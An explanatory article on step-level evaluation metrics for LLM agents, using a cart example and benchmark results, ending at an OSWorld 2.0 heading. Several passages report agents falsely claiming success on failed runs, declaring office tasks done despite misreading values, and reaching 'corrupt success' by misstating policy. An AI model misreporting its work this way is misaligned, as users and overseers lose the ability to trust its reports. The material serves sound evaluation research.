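# Step-level metrics for LLM agents: action precision, key-step coverage and backtracking

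## What end-point success leaves out

An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots) operate software to carry out a task. Someone types an instruction, such as to book a flight, and the model chooses what to click, type or run until it considers the task finished. The software can be a web browser, a phone, a desktop, a code repository or a set of tools that the model calls by name. Researchers usually score these agents by end-point success, a yes-or-no check of whether the agent completed the task, and average the results over many tasks to get the success rate. Step-level metrics measure what share of the agent's actions were right, how many of the required actions it performed, and how often it backtracked or repeated the same steps.

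### Steps and trajectories

An agent sees only part of the computer it works on. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the computer's state at time t, s_t, which includes every running process, from the observation o_t, which may be only a screenshot of the front window. The agent picks an action a_t based on the observation and the instruction. *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) lists possible actions, including clicking, dragging, typing, scrolling, going back a page and running code. A step is one action together with the observations before and after it. The whole sequence, τ = ((o_0, a_0), (o_1, a_1), …), is the trajectory, and it ends when the agent has fulfilled the instruction or reached a step limit.

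Each benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) chooses what counts as one action, so step counts from different benchmarks are rarely directly comparable. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) counts both raw steps on the screen and "semantic" steps, which change the website's underlying state, such as submitting a search or opening an item's page. On its ten purpose-built websites, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 14.3 raw steps and 9.3 semantic steps per task, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, took 35.0 and 14.0. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of single web controls such as date pickers and sliders, allows 20 steps per task. In one of its four set-ups, a step can include up to four actions, so the 20-step limit allows up to 80 actions.

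### Checking the end point

An agent's report that it completed a task is poor evidence that it did. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that tells the user a flight is booked, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

How evaluators check the outcome depends on the task. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* that evaluators run unit tests on code, compare the final state with a correct one when the agent has to change records, and compare its answer with a known one when it has to find information. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real bug reports from Python projects and passes a solution only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. WebArena, a set of browser tasks, checks the site's underlying data to confirm that an order exists, because a confirmation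 screen alone is weak evidence. OSWorld does the same for a full desktop, using scripts that inspect files, application settings and database contents.

One ComponentBench task shows how exact such a check can be. A page holds three similar tables, for orders, invoices and payouts. The agent must filter the invoices to late payments in euros and click that table's "Apply" button. The checking program reads the live state of the page and requires that both filters are applied and the other two tables remain unfiltered, so an agent that selects the right filters but doesn't click "Apply" fails.

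Even careful checks sometimes give wrong scores. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of scientific code, partly because the grader marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%.

Models also behave differently between runs, so evaluators often repeat each task. An agent that succeeds on 75% of runs will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³). Repeating a task measures how reliably the agent succeeds, but not what happened during each run.

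### The cheapest blue desk lamp

Three agents are asked to put the cheapest blue desk lamp in a web shop's cart. An evaluator scores their steps against a reference annotation, which is a record of correct behaviour. The annotation lists five key steps: search for desk lamps, filter to blue, sort by price, open the cheapest, and add it to the cart.

| Run | What the agent does | Steps | Outcome |
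|---|---|---|---|
| A | searches for desk lamps; filters to blue; sorts by price; opens a wrong lamp; goes back; opens the right lamp; adds it to the cart | 7 | success |
| B | searches for desk lamps; filters to blue; sorts by price; stops and claims to be done | 3 | failure |
| C | searches for "blue desk lamp"; reads the prices on the results page and opens the cheapest; adds it to the cart | 3 | success |

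A search counts as one step here, though a log of raw input would show a click, some typing and the Enter key. Reading and B's closing claim don't count as actions. The end-point check is based on the cart's contents, so A and C pass and B fails.

### Different runs, same score

Run B got as far as a sorted list of blue lamps, but it scores zero, the same as an agent that never found the search box. Chung and colleagues describe a real example from a task that asked for a fire emoji on a colleague's message. One agent found the right thread but applied the wrong emoji, while another never located the message. A developer would fix these two agents in different ways, but couldn't tell from the score which fix each one needs.

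Run B also ended with a false report. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese phone apps, classes this as "early termination" and separates it from runs in which the agent completes the task but keeps going until the step limit. The benchmark counts both as failures because success requires the agent to complete the task and declare it complete.

Agents often report success on runs that failed, at least in some settings. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs from a customer-service benchmark in which a program compares the final database with the correct one. Agents claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail ones, but in only 3% of those in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani used text patterns to identify these claims, and human readers agreed with the classifications on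 91.5% of a sample. On a second benchmark, run with older models such as GPT-4o, agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they gave an explicit verdict on their own work.

Successful runs can also differ in efficiency. A and C both leave the right lamp in the cart, but A takes more than twice as many steps. Real agents can be even more wasteful. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), which added human-made trajectories to the OSWorld tasks, found that leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. More recently, Guan and colleagues found that even their fastest configuration took 3.7 times as long as a person on the same tasks. Each extra step takes time, costs money and gives the agent another chance to make a mistake.

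An end-point check can also pass an agent that was merely lucky, such as one that clicked on a blue lamp at random and happened to hit the cheapest. It would also pass an agent that reached the right end state by breaking a rule on the way, which Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call "corrupt success". They re-examined runs by three models on a customer-service benchmark, using one of the three, GPT-5, as the judge. It classed 27 to 78% of the reported successes as corrupt, for example because the agent had misstated a policy or ignored what the customer asked for. The exact shares deserve some caution because GPT-5 was also judging its own runs. The researchers read 131 of the cases themselves and found that some successes were accidental, brought about by the simulated customer's behaviour.

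The loss grows as agents improve. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, and only when both answers are equally likely. If an agent succeeds 98 times in 100, each result carries about 0.14 bit on average. Some benchmarks already have success rates this high. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all score 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Inspecting the runs showed that agents lose most of the remaining points by misreading values on the screen, and that they usually report the work as done anyway.

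### What the measures ask, and what they need

Three step-level metrics recover much of the information that a pass-or-fail result leaves out. Action precision is the share of the agent's steps that count as correct. Key-step coverage is the share of the task's required key steps that the agent performed. The backtracking ratio is the share of steps that return to an earlier state or reverse earlier work.

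Action precision and key-step coverage are based on two metrics used to evaluate search engines. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the engine retrieves. Action precision is precision over the agent's steps, and key-step coverage is recall over the key steps.

A metric's published name doesn't reliably show whether it measures action precision or key-step coverage. Sager and colleagues use "step success rate" for the accuracy of an agent's predicted actions. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) uses the same term for the share of a human's steps that the agent completed, so an agent that performed all three human steps scores 3/3, whatever else it did in between.

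Judging whether a step was right or required needs a reference annotation, which can take several forms. The simplest is a reference path, one recorded sequence of actions that completes the task. For ComponentBench, a person carried out each of 2,910 tasks twice, and the shorter recording became the reference. A list of key steps is less restrictive because it can leave open how the agent gets from one to the next. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) supplies more than 2,800 subgoals for about 300 desktop tasks and has LLM judges decide which of them a run fulfilled. A graph of the application, with screens or states as nodes and actions as edges, can hold many acceptable paths at once. Finally, a human or an LLM judge can label single steps as right or wrong. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 in this way to trace failures to particular turns of a conversation.

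All of these measures take more work than checking the cart, and they can penalise an agent for solving the task in an unexpected way. Run C, for example, never uses the filter or the sort button, but its user would have no complaint. Anthropic's guide warns that tests requiring particular actions in a particular order are brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. It says that grading the result is often better than grading the steps, but it still recommends partial credit on tasks with several components.

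Sager and colleagues want task success to remain the primary measure for a different reason. One wrong action in a long run barely changes an average over steps, yet it can ruin the result. Guan and colleagues give a calculation that supports this point. If a task depends on five interactions and the agent gets each right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task only about 33% of the time. Both arguments are reasons not to rank agents by step-level scores in place of success, but they are much weaker as objections to using those scores to explain a success rate.

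### Offline and online evaluation

In offline evaluation, the evaluator shows the agent a screen from a human recording, asks for the next action, and compares it with what the human did. The evaluator then moves on to the next recorded screen whatever the agent answered, without ever running the software. Mind2Web, with 2,350 demonstrations on 137 real websites, works this way. The method takes few resources and gives the same result every time, but a wrong action has no consequences, as Yehudai and colleagues point out, so errors cannot accumulate.

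An agent tested on recorded screens also cannot recover from a mistake. In run A, it would choose the wrong lamp at the fourth step and the evaluator would mark a miss, but the next screen would show the right lamp anyway, so the agent would never take the detour or return from it. Run C would start with a miss, because its search terms differ from the recorded ones.

Offline success requires every predicted action to match the recording, so it is a lower bound on what an agent can do. Sager and colleagues cite an agent whose success rate rose from 12% offline to 36% when it worked on live websites and people judged the results.

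In online evaluation, the agent acts in running software, so its mistakes change what it sees next, and evaluators can observe loops, detours and recoveries. However, live websites change, which makes results hard to repeat, and a program that checks only the final state does not assess individual actions. Sager and colleagues concluded in 2025 that step-level metrics existed only for offline datasets.

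Chung and colleagues avoided the need for human annotators by building the websites themselves. Each click goes to an underlying model of the site, which updates its state and redraws the page, so the log of states is exact. This works only when the evaluator controls the site's inner workings, and for other software someone still has to decide which steps were right.

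## Action precision: what share of the agent's steps were right

Action precision is the number of steps an evaluator marks correct divided by the total number of steps in the run. In run A of the lamp example, the agent took seven steps. Opening the wrong lamp was a mistake and going back only undid it, so A's precision is 5/7, or 71%. Run B's search, filter and sort were all correct, so it scores 3/3, as does run C. The run that failed has a perfect score, while run A, one of the two that succeeded, has the lowest.

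Deciding which steps are correct is the hard part. Run C scores 100% if the evaluator counts a step as correct when it helped get the lamp into the cart, but it may score lower if the evaluator compares its steps with a recorded path.

### Matching one action

An action has several parts, and the evaluator has to choose which must match. *Mobile-Bench-v2* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for phone agents, describes a click by the corners of a box on the screen, a scroll by one of four directions, and typing by the text itself. Evaluators normally compare the type of action first, since a click and a scroll can't match, and then the details.

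For a click, the main detail to check is the target. Some software lists its buttons and fields with an identifier for each, so the evaluator can compare identifiers, but these can change between sessions. In *DeltaReplay*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a phone agent that reuses steps from stored runs. They note that a button might be element 23 in the recording and element 26 on the current screen, so their agent looks for the button by its place in the page's structure. Offline evaluation avoids this problem because the agent sees the recorded screen itself.

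Other agents give only screen coordinates. The evaluator can then accept any click that lands inside the target's box, so the tolerance depends on the button's size. If the agent gives a box instead, a common test is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 40 pixels, one shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 3,200 of 4,800 square pixels, so their IoU is 0.67. The evaluator also has to set a minimum IoU. A high minimum rejects clicks that would have worked, while a low one can accept a click on a neighboring button.

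Typed text raises a similar choice. "Blue desk lamp" fails an exact comparison with "desk lamp", but a rule based on shared words would give it most of the credit. Partial credit is reasonable for a search box but dangerous for a bank transfer, where one extra zero changes the amount sent. Evaluators can also score only part of an action. Sager and colleagues mention "element accuracy", which checks only whether the agent picked the right element.

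In *BacktrackAgent*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a phone agent to check the result of each action and try again if it looks wrong. On Mobile3M, a large set of phone tasks, the agent's boxes matched the recording at 84.9% of steps and its text at 83.2%, but both matched at every step in only 33.5% of tasks. Every box matched in 43% of tasks, close to the 46% expected if errors were independent over the average 4.8 steps (0.849^4.8).

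The same agent reached the recorded final page in 54.1% of tasks. So in at least a fifth of all tasks, it reached that page even though one or more of its actions failed the matching rules.

### Matching a sequence

In offline evaluation, the agent predicts one action for each recorded action, so the evaluator always knows which two to compare. In a live run, the agent may take more or fewer steps than the human did, or the same steps in a different order. The evaluator then needs a rule for matching steps between the two sequences.

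Exact matching compares the agent's actions with the reference actions position by position. In-order matching allows extra actions in between, but requires every reference action to appear in the right order. The longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest list of actions that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. It gives partial credit when only some of the reference actions appear in order. Any-order matching counts each reference action that appears anywhere in the run, but only once, so repeating an action earns no extra credit.

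Suppose a person recorded four actions on a booking form: enter the name, enter the date, enter the city, and submit. One agent starts with the city, and another submits the form before filling it in.

| Rule | city, name, date, submit | submit, name, date, city |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position | 1/4 | 0/4 |
| In order, all required | fail | fail |
| Longest common subsequence | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Any order | 4/4 | 4/4 |

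The agent that starts with the city does nothing wrong, while the other submits an empty form. Exact matching gives both agents poor scores, any-order matching gives both full marks, and the LCS is the same for both. A fair rule would have to account for which actions depend on which. Sager and colleagues note that an agent can usually fill in the fields of a form in any order, but has to look up the user's availability before it proposes a meeting time.

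Exact matching has a more basic flaw: one exploratory step can make every later correct action count as wrong. *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this for AndroidArena, a benchmark of tasks in 13 Google phone apps. In its example, each letter is an action, the reference sequence is ABCDEFG, and the agent's run is AXYBUVWEFFFGZ. The agent tries X and Y before B, so B is fourth instead of second, and every action after it is shifted too. Exact matching gives credit only for A, whereas the longest common subsequence (LCS) is ABEFG, five actions long.

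Xing and colleagues define three scores using this alignment. L is the length of the reference (7 here) and L̂ is the length of the agent's run (13).

- **Task reward** is TR = Σ γ^(L−i) · 1_i, summed over the reference actions. The term 1_i equals 1 if action i is in the LCS and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives more weight to actions near the end. With γ = 0.5, the example earns 1.80 out of a possible 1.98.
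- **Task completion ratio** is TCR = k/L, where k is the position in the reference of the last matched action. G comes seventh, so the ratio is 7/7.
- **Reversed redundancy ratio** is RRR = L/L̂, here 7/13, or 0.54. A higher value means fewer surplus steps.

Action precision, which none of these metrics measures, would be 5/13 (38%) under the same alignment. The agent performed 5/7 (71%) of the reference. The completion ratio measures how far the agent got, not how much it did on the way, so it is at its maximum here even though the agent never did C or D. The two missing actions do lower the task reward, but with γ = 0.5 they reduce the total by less than a tenth.

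The redundancy ratio has a different weakness, which is that an agent can improve it by giving up early. Run B took three steps where the reference took five, so its ratio is 5/3, higher than the 1 that a perfect run along the reference would get. Xing and colleagues seem to have dealt with this by giving failed runs a zero, though their formula doesn't include that rule. They stopped single-app runs after 15 steps, so without those zeros no ratio should fall below 1/15, or 0.067, yet the model LLaMA2-70B averaged 0.047.

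Their results also show that progress and success can move in opposite directions. GPT-4's completion ratio rose from 0.69 on tasks within one app to 0.75 on tasks across two apps, but its success rate fell from 76% to 57%. GPT-4 also judged success in these tests, so the success rates are less certain than the completion ratios.

### Offline accuracy, live precision and step economy

A paper that reports on the quality of an agent's steps may mean any of three quantities, which have different denominators.

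| Quantity | Calculation | Effect of a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Offline step success rate | recorded steps predicted correctly ÷ recorded steps | one miss; the next screen stays the same |
| Precision over a live run | correct steps ÷ steps the agent took | one miss, and often further steps to repair it |
| Step economy | steps the agent took ÷ fewest steps needed | a longer run |

The offline step success rate is also called "partial match" and "action accuracy", according to Sager and colleagues. Its denominator is the number of steps in the human's recording, and the agent makes exactly one prediction for each step. Precision and recall are therefore the same number, and an agent can't lower its score by taking extra steps or raise it by taking fewer. The rate measures how often the agent picks the recorded action when every earlier step was correct.

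Like offline task success, the rate can underestimate an agent that takes a valid alternative or is scored against a mislabelled recording. Xu and colleagues worry that it can also overestimate an agent, because a high score may show only that the agent has learned the annotators' preferences, and such an agent may do worse when a task has several solutions.

Measuring precision over a live run requires a label for each step the agent took. For example, Bai and colleagues recently sampled 150 steps that DeltaReplay had taken on phone tasks and showed an LLM judge, Claude Fable 5.1, the goal, the action and the screens before and after it. The judge labeled 117 steps as correct, 20 as having no effect, 11 as harmful and 2 as unclear. Excluding the unclear steps, precision was 117/148, or 79.1%.

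The sample behind that figure contains 50 steps from each of DeltaReplay's three ways of choosing a step (replaying a stored one, adapting a stored one, or asking the underlying model), so the figure doesn't quite describe the agent as a whole. In actual use, the underlying model chose 78% of the steps, and its precision was the lowest of the three, at 75.5%. Weighting the three by how often the agent used them gives an overall precision of about 77%. No human checked the labels.

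Action precision also depends on what the judge counts as correct. Bai and colleagues asked for "a sensible step toward the goal". For OSWorld-Pro, Dong had people label the steps in runs that averaged 55 steps, and found that 59.8% of steps made progress on a subgoal and 10.6% completed one. The agents and tasks differ from those in DeltaReplay, but even for a single set of runs, precision could be 60% or 11%, depending on whether the evaluator counts every step that makes progress or only those that complete a subgoal.

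### Averaging over tasks

Precision for a whole benchmark requires an average over runs of different lengths. Macro averaging computes a score for each run and then averages the scores, so every run counts equally. Micro averaging pools all the steps and divides once, so every step counts equally and long runs carry more weight. Two agents that each attempt one short and one long task can change places depending on the method:

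| | Short task | Long task | Macro average | Micro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 2/2 | 9/18 | 75% | 11/20 = 55% |
| Agent Y | 1/2 | 15/18 | 67% | 16/20 = 80% |

X scores higher under macro averaging because it did the short task perfectly, while Y scores higher under micro averaging because most of the steps belong to the long task. For the three lamp runs, the macro average is 90% and the micro average is 11/13, or 85%.

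Sager and colleagues find that macro averaging is the usual method in research on computer use, where Mind2Web established it. In an offline dataset like Mind2Web, the recordings fix the length of each task, so each method's weights are the same for every agent. In live runs, the weights depend on the agent's behaviour. One failed run of 100 steps can outweigh a dozen short successes under micro averaging. Under macro averaging, a run in which the agent takes three correct steps and gives up gets a perfect score and counts as much as a long successful run.

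### Agents that stop early score high

Run B has perfect precision because the agent stopped before it took a wrong step. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in real agents. The study ran five models on 200 tasks each, producing 1,000 trajectories. The tasks came from four existing benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia pages; GAIA, which requires web research; BFCL, which tests tool use; and τ²-Bench, in which the agent deals with a simulated customer. People with computer science training then labelled all 8,509 messages that the agents wrote.

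The annotators labelled each step +1, 0 or −1. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, which includes fixing an earlier mistake. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. It gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, as when the agent misreads a tool's output, breaks a policy, or repeats a failed action without changing its approach. Fan and colleagues included the 0 to avoid penalizing the exploration that agents often need in an unfamiliar system. Under their scheme, going back from the wrong lamp in run A would probably earn +1, which would raise A's precision to 6/7.

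Under an error-propagation rule, every later step that depends on a mistake also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to a part of the task that it doesn't affect. This removes many doubtful cases for the annotators, but it also makes precision depend heavily on when a run ends. An agent that makes its first mistake at step 3 and builds on it until the run ends at step 10 has a precision of 2/10. If it had stopped right after the mistake, its precision would have been 2/3, even though it would have been no closer to completing the task.

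Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the smallest of the five models, completed the fewest tasks, but a relatively high share of its steps were correct. Fan and colleagues found that it tended to quit difficult tasks early, before it could make more errors.

Across all five models, successful runs still had much higher precision than failed ones:

| Benchmark | Correct steps in successful runs | Correct steps in failed runs |
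|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 82.3% | 25.5% |
| GAIA | 80.9% | 27.1% |
| BFCL | 91.8% | 64.3% |
| τ²-Bench | 89.3% | 47.3% |

The gap is smallest on BFCL, where almost two thirds of the steps in failed runs were correct. BFCL ends a round as soon as the model writes anything other than a tool call, and it is the only one of the four benchmarks on which failed runs were shorter than successful ones (9.6 steps against 11.5). On GAIA, failed runs were almost twice as long as successful ones. The position of the first error also matters. On HotpotQA and GAIA, it often came at the first step, so the propagation rule could mark down most of the run, while on τ²-Bench it tended to come later.

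These labels are fairly reliable. Two people labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767. The annotators could see labels from three LLMs, which might have pulled them towards the same answers. When a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without that help, they matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, so the effect was probably modest.

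Labelling thousands of steps by hand is slow, so evaluators would like to use LLM judges instead. Fan and colleagues tested 20 of them. The best, Gemini 3 Flash in its thinking mode, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps, but it correctly identified the first wrong step (or the absence of one) in only 65.8% of trajectories. The best open model scored 68.5% and 52.0% on the same two measures. On the longest quarter of trajectories, the judges' step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and their first-error accuracy by 11 to 22.

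Newer models may well judge steps more accurately, but the direction of the errors is still a concern. Both judges that Fan and colleagues examined in detail gave +1 too often and were least accurate on neutral steps. This bias inflates precision, so if Claude Fable 5.1 has it too, DeltaReplay's 79% is too high.

Despite these problems, step labels were useful when combined with a judgement of success. Fan and colleagues had five LLM judges choose the best of eight attempts at each GAIA task. When the judges simply picked an attempt they believed had succeeded, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking chose a correct one 56.6% of the time. This rose to 64.2% when it used step labels to decide between the apparently successful attempts, and the other four judges also improved. Three of the five judges did worse when choosing by precision alone than when relying on the judgement of success. Without the propagation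 rule, DeepSeek's combined result fell from 64.2% to 50.9%.

### Steps taken and steps needed

Precision doesn't show whether the agent took a longer route than necessary. An agent that followed the five-step lamp reference exactly would score 5/5, the same precision as run C's 3/3. Step economy measures this difference by comparing the number of steps taken with the fewest the task requires. Run A took 1.4 times as many steps as the reference but 2.3 times as many as C, so its step economy depends on whether the evaluator has found the shortest route. Failed runs need separate treatment because run B took as few steps as C but left the cart empty.

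*OSWorld-Human* combines economy and success in one number. Two graduate students worked out the shortest route they could find for each of the 369 OSWorld desktop tasks, checked each other's work, and confirmed that the routes succeeded. The weighted efficiency score (WES) then has two parts:

- WES⁺ is the average over all tasks of human steps ÷ agent steps, with a zero for each failed task.
- WES is WES⁺ × (1 − average steps on failed tasks ÷ step limit), which penalises an agent for using up its allowance on tasks that it fails.

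Suppose an agent completes half of its tasks, always taking twice as many steps as the human, and uses half of its step limit when it fails. Its WES⁺ is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and its WES is 12.5%.

The results cover agents up to mid-2025. The best, Agent S2 running on Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of tasks and had a WES of 15.6%. A stricter version of WES counts several human actions, such as clicking a field, typing and pressing Enter, as one step if a person could perform them all from the same screenshot. The agent scored 9.6% on that version.

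The project's figure of 2.7 to 4.3 times the necessary steps comes from dividing 41.4 by these two scores. Because WES also includes a penalty for failed tasks, this range can overstate how many extra steps successful runs took. In the invented example above, the same division gives 50 ÷ 12.5 = 4, although the agent took only twice as many steps as the human on the tasks it completed.

Ranking agents by WES instead of completion rate changes the order of some. InfantAgent completed 35.0% of tasks and UI-TARS-72B-DPO completed 23.7%, but UI-TARS had the higher WES, 11.0% against 8.4%.

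The newer ComponentBench, by Guan and colleagues, reports the share of tasks that an agent solved within the human's number of steps, alongside its overall success rate. This separates success from efficiency without a penalty for extra steps. Working from screenshots alone, Gemini 3 Flash solved 85.4% of the tasks overall, 65.0% within the human's step count and 77.8% within twice that count. On a harder set of 912 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.4% overall, but only 34.1% within the human's count. When agents could refer to page elements by number instead of giving coordinates, the median successful run took as many steps as the human's. Tasks in the full set average only 2.7 human steps, so they can't measure how many extra steps an agent takes on long tasks.

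An agent that matches a human's step count can still be much slower. The fastest set-up on ComponentBench, one of those that used numbered elements, took 3.7 times as long as a person. On longer, more complex tasks, *OSExpert* (2026) found that agents took roughly 5 to 50 times as long as human experts, partly because they made a new plan after every change on the screen. Surplus steps also add more time the later they come. The agents in the OSWorld-Human study sent the model a history of all earlier steps at each step, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

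## Key-step coverage: how many of the required steps were done

In the lamp example, run A did all five key steps (search, filter, sort, open the cheapest, add it to the cart), so its key-step coverage is 5/5. Its detour to the wrong lamp doesn't lower this score. Run B searched, filtered and sorted, which gives 3/5. Run C searched, opened the cheapest blue lamp and put it in the cart, which also gives 3/5.

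B and C also had the same action precision, 3/3, so the two measures together can't distinguish B, which left the cart empty, from C, which did what the user asked. B skipped the two steps that produce the result and C skipped two it didn't need, but coverage depends only on how many steps are missing.

### Choosing the key steps

A key step is supposed to be one that every correct solution includes. Run C shows that the lamp list includes steps that are not required, because an agent that can read the prices needs neither the filter nor the sort button. An annotator who watches only one person do the task can easily mark such optional steps as required.

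A stricter annotator might keep only the last two steps. A and C would then score 2/2 and B 0/2, which is correct but repeats the result of the end-point check. As annotators apply the test more strictly, fewer steps remain and coverage adds less information to the success rate. A longer list gives more detail about failed runs but is more likely to penalise a successful one.

### Weights and order

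Let m_k equal 1 if the agent performed key step k and 0 if it didn't, and let K be the number of key steps. Coverage can take three forms:

- Plain coverage is Σ m_k / K.
- Weighted coverage is Σ w_k · m_k / Σ w_k, where w_k is the weight of step k.
- Strictly ordered coverage is j/K, where j is the number of key steps the agent performed in order before the first one it missed.

Suppose searching, filtering and sorting each have a weight of 1, opening the right lamp's page has a weight of 2, and adding the lamp to the cart has a weight of 3.

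| Run | Plain | Weighted | Strictly ordered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/5 | 8/8 | 5/5 | success |
| B | 3/5 | 3/8 | 3/5 | failure |
| C | 3/5 | 6/8 | 1/5 | success |

The weights separate B from C only because someone decided in advance that the last steps matter most, and C still loses a quarter of the credit even though its result was perfect. Strict-order scoring puts the failed run ahead of C, because C missed the second step and so gets no credit for the fourth and fifth. Scoring by the longest common subsequence is more lenient and gives C 3/5 again. Strict order is reasonable only when each step depends on the one before it.

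### Turning a key step into a check

Once annotators have chosen the steps, they need a way to detect each one. The lamp task could use any of these checks:

| Kind of check | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Address | the page address contains "desk+lamp" | the shop changes how it writes addresses |
| Page element | the agent ticked the box marked "Blue" | another control does the same job |
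| State | the cart's record holds the right product number | the evaluator has no access to the shop's data |
| Text | the screen shows "Price: low to high" | a pop-up covers the text |
| Description judged by a model | "the results show only blue lamps" | the model misreads the screenshot |

Coverage also depends on how strict each check is. Run C typed "blue desk lamp", which passes a check for an address that contains "desk+lamp" but fails one that requires exactly those search terms. With the exact check, C's plain coverage would drop to 2/5, below B's.

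### From key nodes to essential states

Two benchmarks from 2024 did much to establish the idea. WebCanvas, by Pan and colleagues, ran tasks from the offline dataset Mind2Web on live websites. Human annotators marked "key nodes", the points that any correct route must pass through, and attached a check to each. The checks tested the page's address, the element the agent had used, or the value it had entered. Some required an exact match, some only that certain text be present, and others used a language model to judge whether the meaning was the same. The agent could take any route between key nodes.

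AgentBoard, by Ma and colleagues, applied a similar idea to games, simulated households and tool use as well as websites. Its progress rate at step t is r_t = max f(s_i, g) over all steps i up to t, where f measures, from 0 to 1, how well the state s_i matches the goal g. For many tasks, people split the goal into subgoals, and f is the share of these that the state fulfils. Because the formula takes the maximum, an agent keeps its credit even if it later undoes the work. An agent that put the right lamp in the cart and then removed it would still have a progress rate of 1.

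Writing a program for each check takes skilled work, which *A3* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid by using plain language. A3 tests phone agents on 201 tasks in 20 popular Android apps and breaks each task into "essential states". A flight search on Booking.com has seven: the app is open, the agent has selected a one-way flight, each of the two cities is right, the date is right, the number of adults is right, and the results are on the screen. The user can write the list or have GPT-4o write it. The researchers checked 30 of GPT-4o's lists and found no errors, though 30 is a small sample.

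An LLM judge then looks at a few consecutive screenshots at a time, along with data about the elements on them, and picks out the states that the agent has achieved, continuing until the end of the run. Chai and colleagues used this sliding window because a single image of a whole run became too compressed for the judge to read reliably once the run had six or more screens. They call the resulting coverage score the essential state achieved rate.

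*WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for 181 office tasks on Windows, with about five checkpoints per task. An LLM drafts the checkpoints, and a second pass removes wording that prescribes a specific action. "Click button X" becomes something like "the target file is open", so an agent gets credit whether it used a menu, a keyboard shortcut or a double click. People then verify that each checkpoint is essential to the task.

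Li and colleagues also tested how well their judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, detects individual checkpoints. On 518 checkpoints, it agreed closely with the consensus of two human annotators (Cohen's κ = 0.867). The evidence for A3's judges is less direct because it seems to concern verdicts on whole tasks. Single models judged 80 to 86% of 50 tasks correctly, and the researchers estimate that voting among three models raises this to over 92%.

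### Process checks that end in one verdict

Some benchmarks check intermediate steps but don't report what share of them the agent performed. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is one of these, with over 200 phone tasks. In its opening example, an agent has to buy the cheapest wireless mouse. The final screen shows a mouse ready for purchase whether or not the agent compared prices, so a judge who sees only that screen would pass the agent either way.

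ProBench therefore gives its judge a written record of the agent's actions as well as the last screenshot. After each click, a program finds the smallest clickable element at that point and copies its label. If the element has no label, the program uses its internal name, such as "filter_icon", and the labels of the elements inside it. Alternatively, a model can compare the screenshots before and after the click and describe what changed. The judge's verdicts were correct 89.7% of the time with the first method and 94.1% with the second, though the published results use the first.

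The best agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded on 45.6% of the tasks that can be judged from the last screen and on 27.9% of those that also require particular steps. The two groups contain different tasks, so the second may simply be harder. The judge has no list of key steps and must work out from the instruction which were necessary, which could penalise runs like run C. Yang and colleagues fault Gemini for scrolling through a page of goggles instead of sorting them by price, but scrolling is a valid method if the agent reads every price. They name the yes-or-no verdict as a limitation and suggest measuring degrees of progress instead.

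*SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) evaluates runs on its 340 phone tasks in two ways. For the 300 tasks within one app, annotators list text that must appear on the final screen. A program searches the screenshots for this text, starting from the last, and passes a run to an LLM judge only if it finds the text. This first check takes little compute and removes runs that never got near the goal.

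The other 40 tasks involve two or three apps. For example, the agent might have to find a job on LinkedIn and then save the company's name in a notes app. A model splits the task into one subtask per app, and a person reviews the split. Another model divides the agent's run in the same way, and a judge then checks the subtasks in order until one fails. This resembles strictly ordered coverage, but Chen and colleagues report only whether all the subtasks passed. The best agent completed 6 of the 40 tasks. Chen and colleagues also mention agents that nearly finished but made a small mistake and got no credit.

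| Benchmark | Who marks the key steps | What detects them | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebCanvas | people | rules for addresses, elements and values, sometimes a model | coverage and success |
| AgentBoard | people | rules for each environment | highest progress so far |
| A3 | people or GPT-4o | LLM judges | coverage and success |
| WindowsWorld | an LLM, then people | an LLM judge | coverage and success |
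| ProBench | nobody in advance | an LLM judge with a record of clicks | success |
| SPA-Bench | people, or a model with human review | text search and LLM judges | success |

### OSWorld 2.0: partial credit for the result

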